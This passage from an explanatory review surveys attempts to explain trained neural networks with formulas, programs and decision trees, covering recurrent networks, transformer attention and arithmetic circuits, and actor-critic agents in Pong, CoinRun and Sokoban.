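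When Tolmachev and Engel made the irrelevant evidence stronger than in training, it influenced the answers of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks, as the circuits predicted. This is better evidence for the circuits than their fit, which explained only 71% to 92% of the variance in the networks' states. The hidden states and fixed points also differed between the three activation functions on two other tasks, but the researchers fitted circuits only for the main task.

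We therefore can't infer a network's mechanism from its task, as with the clock and pizza networks. The training data showed only that irrelevant evidence shouldn't affect the answer within a certain range, and both mechanisms satisfy that.

Earlier studies found that networks of different designs often share the same pattern of connections between fixed points. Tolmachev and Engel reply that this pattern does not include where the fixed points are, so networks can share it and still use different mechanisms.

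We can't safely infer a recurrent network's mechanism from its task, even when many networks trained on that task find the same solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 tanh networks on a similar task from different random starting weights. All 40 found the same solution, which stores a running total along lines of fixed points. They then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that a linear formula could use to predict the earlier networks' activity. These networks also learned the task, but their states oscillated instead of moving along a line.

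These alternatives sometimes did better than the usual solution in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. They also had fixed points, but didn't appear to use them directly to store the total. An analyst who expected the usual solution could find these fixed points and still miss how the network stores the total.

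## Transformers: functions whose weights depend on the input

After training, a convolutional or recurrent network combines signals using the same weights for every input. A transformer also has fixed weights, but it uses them to calculate a second set, which determines how much each part of a text affects the others. This second set changes with every input, so even a small piece of a transformer is hard to summarise in a readable formula.

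### Attention with two tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Attention gives each token a query and a key, as in the bracket networks, and also a value, which is the information that attention can pass to other tokens. The model computes each of the three by multiplying the token's list by a different fixed matrix.

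Suppose a text has two tokens with keys k₁ and k₂ and values v₁ and v₂, and let q be the query of the second token. The network scores each token by multiplying q and the token's key entry by entry and adding the results, which gives q·k₁ and q·k₂. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. The weight on the first token is

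w = e^(q·k₁) / (e^(q·k₁) + e^(q·k₂)) = sigmoid(q·k₁ − q·k₂),

and the output at the second token is wv₁ + (1 − w)v₂.

If w were constant, this would be a simple linear mix of two values. But w depends on q, k₁ and k₂, which all depend on the tokens. In the simplest case, each token is a single number and all three matrices equal 1, so a token's query, key and value are the token itself. The output is then

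x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) × sigmoid(x₂(x₁ − x₂)).

The table keeps the first token at 3 and changes only the second.

| Second token | Weight on the first token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | −0.93 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.76 |

A linear surrogate would have to give the first token the same coefficient in every row. An exact list of linear pieces, like the one Chu and colleagues derived for ReLU networks, isn't possible either, because the weight changes smoothly.

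### More tokens and more layers

With n tokens, the output at the last one is

(e^(q·k₁)v₁ + … + e^(q·kₙ)vₙ) / (e^(q·k₁) + … + e^(q·kₙ)).

The number of terms grows with the length of the text, so a formula with a fixed list of variables can describe attention only for texts of one length. The search would need an operator that sums over tokens, as it needed one that sums over particles in the physics examples.

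When layers are stacked, the second layer calculates its queries and keys from the first layer's outputs, so its exponents contain ratios of exponentials. As with the repeated steps of a recurrent network, the full formula grows quickly, from 12 nodes for one layer of the two-token example to about 3.8 million for ten layers (counting the sigmoid as one operator). A program with a loop is again much shorter, but its lines describe every transformer of that design, and only the contents of the matrices distinguish one trained model from another.

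Real models also represent each token by a much longer list of numbers. GPT-J, a language model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. It has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 448 heads in total. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every token attends to itself and to all earlier ones, so each head calculates 500,500 scores, and all the heads together calculate about 224 million.

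Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The model adds the MLP's output to the token's list. It is easier to apply symbolic regression to an MLP than to attention, because an MLP handles one token at a time and always takes the same number of inputs.

### Formulas in place of MLPs

Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to replace MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each of its MLPs takes 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. That is far too many variables for a formula search, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They kept 32 directions for the input and 8 for the output. They then used PySR to fit eight formulas per layer, each with up to 32 variables, to 6,000 samples from Wikipedia text.

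Tan and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The unmodified model's perplexity on the test text was 10.79. They compared the formulas with two controls. One reduced the dimensions in the same way but still ran the full MLP, and the other effectively removed the MLP. They started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage.

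| MLPs replaced | Added perplexity: formulas | Added perplexity: reduced dimensions, full MLP | Added perplexity: MLP removed | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% | 13.4% |
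| 6 | 4.26 | 5.64 | 5.67 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |

When formulas replace the MLPs in up to three layers, performance drops by practically the same amount as from the reduction in dimensions alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method is limited by the reduction, not by the use of formulas. With more layers, the formulas do better than the full MLP on reduced signals, probably because PySR fitted them to predict as well as possible from 32 numbers, whereas the MLP was trained to use all 1,536.

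The conclusion doesn't hold for every layer. In the model's second layer, reducing the dimensions added 4.8 to the perplexity, but the formulas added 1,982. The formulas are evidently a very poor approximation of what that layer's MLP does with its 32 main inputs.

Removing one MLP added 0.57 to the perplexity and replacing it with formulas added 0.44, so the formulas recovered only about a fifth of the MLP's contribution. With two to seven layers replaced, they recovered between a quarter and a third. A linear function from the same 32 inputs to the same 8 outputs would be a useful further control, because it might recover some of that without symbolic regression.

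As an engineering result, this is modest but real. Tan and colleagues say that the versions with up to seven replaced layers lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among open models of similar size. Their own measurements support this only up to four layers. With five, the modified model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. (Perplexities of models that split text differently aren't strictly comparable.)

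The formulas explain very little. Tan and colleagues present them as a way to speed up the model and don't interpret them. The formulas would be hard to interpret because each variable is a weighted combination of 1,536 numbers that nobody has labelled. For seven layers, a reader would have 56 formulas, which would cover a small part of what the MLPs do.

### One transformer, five laws of gravity

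Symbolic regression is more likely to work when the variables have names. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

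They then trained the model further to predict the strength of the force on a planet. Using PySR, they searched for a formula that would reproduce these predictions from the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. The formula could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, with at most 20 nodes. Newton's law, m₁m₂/r², fits easily within those limits. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 points and obtained five formulas, shown here without constant multipliers.

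| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues repeated the search on a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search itself wasn't at fault. In a separate test, they trained the transformer on many small made-up tasks, and the results also suggested that it doesn't organise orbits by those quantities.

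The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained model, which computes one function, so the five formulas are five attempts to summarise that function. Three of them don't contain the distance. One of the two masses is a planet's, and in our solar system a planet has at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. So unless the researchers rescaled the masses, either the second formula or the fifth is practically constant. It seems more likely that no short formula in these variables fits the predictions well, and that the search returned whichever poor one happened to do best on each sample.

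The formulas also describe the model after its extra training on forces. They are good evidence that this training didn't lead the model to derive Newton's law from what it had learned about orbits, but they don't show how it predicts positions.

### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token. Neighbouring intervals start training with unrelated lists of numbers, so the model has to learn from examples that they are close together. It had learned this only roughly. The best linear function for reading a coordinate from the trained lists had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. The model needs accurate distances to calculate a force that depends on them.

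Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the model could use, then fitted linear functions, called probes, to predict physical quantities from the model's internal signals.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
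| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The first model is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses without knowing about the force. The Keplerian model also predicted better, since 100 points determine an ellipse more reliably than two noisy points determine a force.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks, because limiting the model to two positions builds in a good deal of Newton's approach. Without a force, a planet would move in a straight line and cover the same distance in each interval. Over a short interval, its departure from this motion is nearly proportional to the force. To predict a third position from only two, a model must compute something close to this departure. The design of the graph networks that did yield force laws similarly built in forces between pairs of particles.

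The Keplerian result matters more for explanation because a transformer with a long memory may have a fairly short description in terms of ellipses. An analyst who gave the search only masses and distances would miss that description. But a probe shows only that a quantity is present in the signals, not that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst has to know beforehand what to look for, and they didn't extract a formula from either model.

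### Formulas for a model's arithmetic

Arithmetic tasks have named variables and known right answers. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in strings of six binary digits, then ran symbolic regression on its answers. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but the default score selected a longer formula each time. They interpret the extra terms as signs of systematic errors.

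For multiplication, the selected formula was

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The second term usually adds or subtracts a few hundredths of x₁, which is tiny compared with the product. But the denominator is almost zero when sin x₀ is about 0.053, which happens for the three-digit numbers 132, 223, 842 and 933. With the constants as printed, the formula gives about −264,000 for 132 × 500, when the right answer is 66,000. The model could conceivably fail at exactly those four numbers, which would be easy to check. More likely, the term slightly reduced the error on the sampled questions and has nothing to do with how the model multiplies.

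Tan and colleagues suggest that counting proved harder because transformers with finite precision can't, in general, count exactly in strings of arbitrary length. These strings had only six digits, however, so this theoretical limit may not be the cause.

### Adding on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked inside GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B to see how they add. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number is a single token in these models, so they don't receive its digits separately.

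"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that a model's list of activations for the number a is close to a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle, and the linear term stretches the circles into a shape the paper calls a generalised helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers with the clock method known from modular addition. For 27 + 35, the circle with period 10 gives 2, the last digit of the answer, and the circle with period 100 gives 62. If noise blurs the position on the period-100 circle, the circles with smaller periods can still distinguish 62 from 61 and 63.

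To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced its internal list for that number with the fitted helix for the original one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer. At the layer where each replacement worked best in GPT-J, the original number's real list raised the score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. A replacement built from the nine directions in which the lists varied most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The choice of function family mattered, and someone who started with polynomials would not have found the reasons the trigonometric family was right.

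In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs build the sum's helix using trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the calculation.

They did find formulas for the inputs to individual neurons, each a sum of linear terms and cosines in a, b and a + b. Using these formulas for the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. Each formula has 27 constants, so the 4,587 neurons need about 124,000. A table of GPT-J's answers to all 10,000 sums would need only 10,000 numbers. The table would reproduce every answer, including the mistakes, so in one sense it would be a perfect functional explanation, but it wouldn't show how the model adds.

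The helix also doesn't fully explain how models represent numbers. It did worse than the nine main directions of variation on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, so models probably use something else as well for those tasks.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They found the parts that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance by their measure. Within those parts, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

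Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of many wrong answers. Other neurons do the same for other sets of numbers, and the right answer gets the highest score because it belongs to more of these sets than the wrong answers do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 paper that builds on their work, lists the types of heuristic they found: numbers in a range, numbers with a given remainder, digit patterns, equal operands, and small sets of division results.

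The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type. But they had defined the types by looking at the neurons, and they counted a match if a neuron's strongest responses overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. Both choices make a high percentage easier to reach, and a label may leave out much of what a neuron does.

The two accounts could both be true of the same neuron. A neuron that follows a cosine with period 10 responds most to numbers with a particular last digit, which makes it a remainder heuristic. One that follows a cosine with period 100 responds to a broad range of numbers, much like a range heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues described when the neurons respond and which answers they promote.

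Reviews of the subject also classify the evidence differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists Zhou and co-workers' 2024 discovery of waves in number representations as evidence for heuristics, while *Close enough?* (2026) treats it as agreeing with the helix. *Close enough?* also describes a third account, in which models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token.

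Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons work together as one method. If they do, a short description of the method should predict most of their behaviour, including on sums the researchers haven't tried. Otherwise, an accurate explanation has to list the neurons. Finding waves isn't enough to decide this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that waves appear in the number representations of all the language models it examined, but that models with similar waves can still differ fundamentally in how they are organised. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves say the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

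### Training a transformer to be a program

Some researchers avoid the problem by training transformers that are easy to translate into code. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restrict the network so that each token carries separate variables, each with a limited number of possible values. Each attention head reads only certain variables and selects a single token by a rule such as "find the token whose position equals this number". Training uses smooth versions of these choices, then makes them discrete at the end so that the network converts directly into a Python program.

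The program computes the same function as the final network. The method worked well on small tasks such as reversing or sorting short lists, but less well as the lists grew longer. It has also been applied to some simple language tasks. A learned program can still be hard to read, because its rules may be long tables with no obvious purpose.

These transformers are explainable because of how researchers trained them, like the recurrent networks designed to make automata easy to extract. An ordinary language model stores many features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers rather than in separate variables, and its attention heads mix information from several tokens instead of selecting one. Forcing definite choices on it after training would change its function, as happened when a mixture of a plus and a minus sign was rounded.

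### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) also replaces a language model's MLPs, but it uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the signals that enter an MLP as input and uses millions of features to predict what that MLP and later ones will add. Researchers try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. SymTorch, by contrast, compresses 1,536 numbers to 32 that have no names.

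The largest replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases, so it is far from a faithful substitute. The proxy fidelity problem applies even when the two agree. To study a particular text, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The corrected version reproduces the original exactly on that text, but only because the error terms contain everything the features don't capture.

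The result is a graph that shows which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, had one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. This looks like a few heuristics arranged into a method, so it fits parts of both accounts of arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried.

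Barez and colleagues liken this kind of work to the extraction of finite automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s. But an automaton is meant to cover every sequence, and each of these graphs covers only one text, so a collection of them isn't yet a function that predicts the model's answer to a new question.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention weights. The researchers copy these weights from the original model's run on the text and hold them fixed. In the two-token example, this amounts to writing the output as 0.88x₁ + 0.12x₂ when the tokens are 3 and 1. The formula is easy to read and correct for that input, but if the second token changes to −1, the first token's true weight drops to 0.02 and the formula gives 2.52 instead of −0.93.

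## Actor-critic networks: two linked functions and a changing set of inputs

In reinforcement learning, a network's outputs are actions, and those actions help determine its next inputs. A surrogate that acts slightly differently may therefore soon receive inputs that the network never would. Many of these networks also compute two functions, one that chooses actions and one that predicts reward.

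### How an actor and a critic learn

At each step, the agent receives a state s, such as a game screen, and takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and a new state s′. The actor is the policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The critic is the value function V(s), which estimates the return, meaning the total future reward if the agent keeps following its policy. Distant rewards usually count for less, so a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1.

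A simple version of the training repeats four steps.

1. Run the actor in state s to get an action, and observe r and s′.
2. Calculate the advantage, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted.
3. Adjust the critic's weights to move V(s) towards r + γV(s′).
4. Adjust the actor's weights to make the action more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, in proportion to the size of A.

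Suppose V(s) = 5, γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 and V(s′) = 6. The new estimate of the return is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the advantage is 6.4 − 5 = 1.4. The critic's prediction for s rises towards 6.4, and the action becomes more probable.

### Which function to explain

The actor and the critic often share most of their layers, since both depend on things like the positions of obstacles. An analyst who finds an obstacle detector in a shared layer can't tell without further tests whether the actor, the critic, or both use it.

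The critic's target also changes during training. Suppose an agent must jump over a pit to reach a coin worth 10, and future rewards aren't discounted. If the agent clears the pit half the time, the state before the jump is worth 5. Once it succeeds nine times in ten, the same state is worth 9, although the pit and the coin haven't changed. A formula for the critic therefore describes both the game and a particular policy, which is an earlier one if the critic hasn't yet adjusted to the current policy.

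Values can also jump where the policy switches actions. For example, a robot might be in a corridor that runs from −1 to 1, with an exit at each end and a reward of −1 for each unit it walks. The best policy goes left from negative positions and right from positive ones. Its value is |x| − 1, which has a corner at zero but no jump. If the trained policy instead switches direction at 0.2, a robot just to the left of that point walks 1.2 units and a robot just to the right walks 0.8. The value jumps from −1.2 to −0.8, and a smooth formula would approximate it poorly.

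After training, the agent needs only the actor, so someone who wants to predict its behaviour should explain the actor rather than the critic. The actor doesn't determine the critic, because doubling every reward doubles the value function but leaves the best actions unchanged. The critic still helps an analyst see which of the actor's choices matter.

### Small mistakes lead to new states

When a surrogate policy makes a mistake, it changes the distribution of inputs it receives next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors compound, and that the upper bound on the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

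Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the surrogate has an average error rate of e on states that the network visits. The surrogate's expected cost then exceeds the network's by at most eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance that the surrogate leaves the network's path during a run is at most 0.1. After that, it may be in states unlike any it was fitted to, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. The extra cost is therefore at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, and it gets close to 10 only if the mistakes come near the start and the surrogate never recovers. Errors affect later steps, as they do in recurrent networks, but here they do so through the environment.

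Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the surrogate, records the states the surrogate reaches, and labels each one with the action the network would take there. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new surrogate to the combined set, and repeats.

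The main term in DAgger's bound is ueT, where e is now the error rate on states that the surrogates reach. The factor u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the network takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the term is 0.1 instead of 10. But Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama point out in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) that u can be as large as T. For example, if one wrong push makes a balanced pole fall, the agent loses all later reward, and the term is 10 again.

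The bound also has a term that shrinks with more rounds of training, and it relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the target family contains a surrogate with a low error rate on all the collected states. The second is that the fitting method does nearly as well over many rounds as the best single surrogate would have done. Bastani and colleagues note that no known method for decision trees guarantees the second.

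### Agreement and reward

Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which the surrogate that agrees more with the expert policy earns less. In a version with 99 steps, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The expert walks left 31 times and then turns down a side passage, where it earns 99. The far right end of the corridor pays 98.5 and the far left end pays nothing. A surrogate that always goes left matches the expert in 32 of 33 decisions and earns 0. One that always goes right matches the expert in 1 of 33 and earns 98.5.

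To tell these mistakes apart, we need Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a surrogate loses equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states it visits and the actions it takes there. The surrogate that always goes left loses all 99 in one decision, at the side passage.

Their method, VIPER, uses this to extract decision trees. It collects states as DAgger does, but draws training examples in proportion to how much reward the worst action would lose in each state, so the tree fits most closely where mistakes would do the most harm. They tested it on the video game Pong, where the original network had learned to estimate Q directly and always won by the maximum of 21 points. The trees received a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of pixels.

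| Average score in Pong | Nodes needed by VIPER | Nodes needed by DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward for balancing a pole on a cart. The tree for controlling a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

A perfect return doesn't guarantee that the tree matches the network. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test runs. A program that checks all possible starting positions then found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node at the top and proved that the new tree never loses, but this proof doesn't apply to the network.

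VIPER was designed to produce policies that a computer can verify, and large trees are acceptable for that. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can't work through the calculations of a deep tree, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. The 769-node tree has 385 leaves, so a reader could follow one decision but would struggle to summarise the policy. The tree may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

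### Copying a network or replacing it

A search can look for a short policy directly, without copying a network. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, ran two kinds of genetic search on three control tasks. One looked for formulas that reproduce a trained network's actions. The other ran each candidate formula in a learned simulation of the task and scored it by the reward it earned. They then tested both sets of formulas on the actual tasks.

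| Task | Complexity of the network as a formula | Formulas that copy the network | Formulas optimised for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 1,581 | Nearly as good as the optimised formulas | Best formulas on average at every complexity |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 2,471 | Worse at almost every complexity, and more variable | Typically better than the network from complexity 11 |
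| Control a simulated industrial plant | 43,617 | Performance collapsed | Better than the network from complexity 11 |

In the hill task, even the single-node formula "action = velocity" got the car to the top, though more slowly than longer formulas did. In the pole task, ten separate searches that optimized for reward produced similar formulas, with nearly the same ratios between the important variables.

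Hein and colleagues think the networks did worse than short formulas because the networks had adapted to errors in the learned simulation. The Lorenz formulas also outperformed a network, by leaving out its mistakes. But an optimised formula is connected to the network only by the task, so the formula's success isn't evidence of what the network computes.

The comparison also put imitation at a disadvantage. The copying search used only states from the network's own runs, so it never corrected a formula's mistakes in the states the formula itself reached. It also didn't give more weight to states where mistakes do the most harm. A search that did both might have copied the networks more successfully.

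Later, *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) also searched directly for short formulas. Across eight environments, its formulas had a better average rank and higher average reward than seven leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

### CoinRun: tracing value to objects

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player avoids enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin at the end of each level. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional actor-critic network on it for about two billion steps. The network receives one 64 × 64 image at a time and has no memory. Its last layer has nine outputs for the actions and one for the value, and the actor and the critic share every earlier layer. Only the coin gives a reward, so the value is roughly the probability of completing the level, reduced slightly for the time it takes to reach the coin.

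Individual pixels make poor variables, so the researchers worked with the signals in the third convolutional layer. They wrote the value as F(a), where a is the list of these signals. They then increased all the signals together from zero to their actual values and added up each signal's contribution to the change in F. These contributions sum exactly to F(a) − F(0). The researchers grouped the signals into a few patterns, many of which corresponded to visible objects. Coins usually raised the value, and saws and enemies usually lowered it.

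Like SHAP scores, these contributions don't specify a function. For example, when signals a₁ and a₂ both equal 1, each has a contribution of one half whether the function is a₁a₂ or (a₁ + a₂)/2. But if a₂ falls to 0, the product becomes 0 and the average becomes 1/2. The researchers acknowledge a further ambiguity when objects appear together. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, a critic could add 1% to the value for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls, with much the same effect.

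The method did reveal some of the critic's mistakes. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the player's own character for a saw. Both errors were brief and neither affected what the agent did, so explaining the critic alone would have made them seem more important than they were.

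To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the pattern for saws, or the one for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Version | Failed because of saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
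| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The researchers had found these patterns through the critic, but removing them changed the agent's actions, so the actor depends on them too. The original network failed far more often when the saws were invisible than the edited network did when they were visible, so the network has ways of detecting saws besides the saw pattern.

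The patterns were also much harder to interpret when the researchers trained the network on only 100 fixed levels. That network completed almost all its training levels but only about 62% to 64% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, which suggests the critic had memorised how many steps were left. The researchers propose that varied training leads to interpretable features, but call this highly unproven.

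### Sokoban: a plan stored on a grid

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. If a surrogate chose the wrong push 1% of the time, it would have about a 45% chance of at least one mistake in 60 pushes, and some of those mistakes would leave the level unsolvable.

Two groups studied Sokoban-playing agents that combine several of the designs discussed so far. Each agent is an actor-critic network with three recurrent convolutional layers. It runs all three layers three times before each move and carries its hidden state to the next move. Nobody gave the agents a model of the game's rules or an algorithm for planning. Unlike a photograph, a Sokoban level has natural units, the squares of its grid, and each position in the hidden state corresponds to one square.

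In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would next push a box off each square, and in which direction. They trained similar probes for the agent's own movements. The probes predicted far more accurately from the hidden state than from the visible board alone. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the plans the probes read from the hidden state gradually became more accurate.

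To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues also changed them. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and added signals to the hidden state that marked the long route as the plan. Adding the signals in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Signals from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

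In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained agent and found they could read its plan without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
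|---|---|
| Future movement of a box | 20 |
| Future movement of the agent | 10 |
| Movement in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

Some channels store moves that are many steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has moved on.

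Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out from the weights how the agent builds a plan. Filters that read the board start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Recurrent filters then extend these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same filters pass back along a path, erasing the blocked route. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

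The researchers tested several parts of this account.

- Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.
- Changing the box and agent channels to indicate a different move made the agent take that move in 88.1% of cases. Changing the agent channels alone worked in only 53.2%, partly because they don't matter while the agent is pushing a box.
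- Removing the connections through which two directions compete left both routes active in a level with two equally good paths.
- Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

The same main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different starting weights. This is a much fuller account than exists for most networks of this size, and because it comes from the weights, it isn't limited to one input. But it leaves more than a fifth of the channels unlabelled, and the tests mostly show that the named parts have the expected effects. A stricter test would be to write the algorithm as a program and compare its moves with the agent's on new levels.

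The account covers the actor much better than the critic. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. They also compare the numbers in these channels to an internal value function, because high numbers help one route get chosen over another. Yet the numbers don't fall as a route gets longer, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. The researchers could make it choose the longer one by exploiting this.
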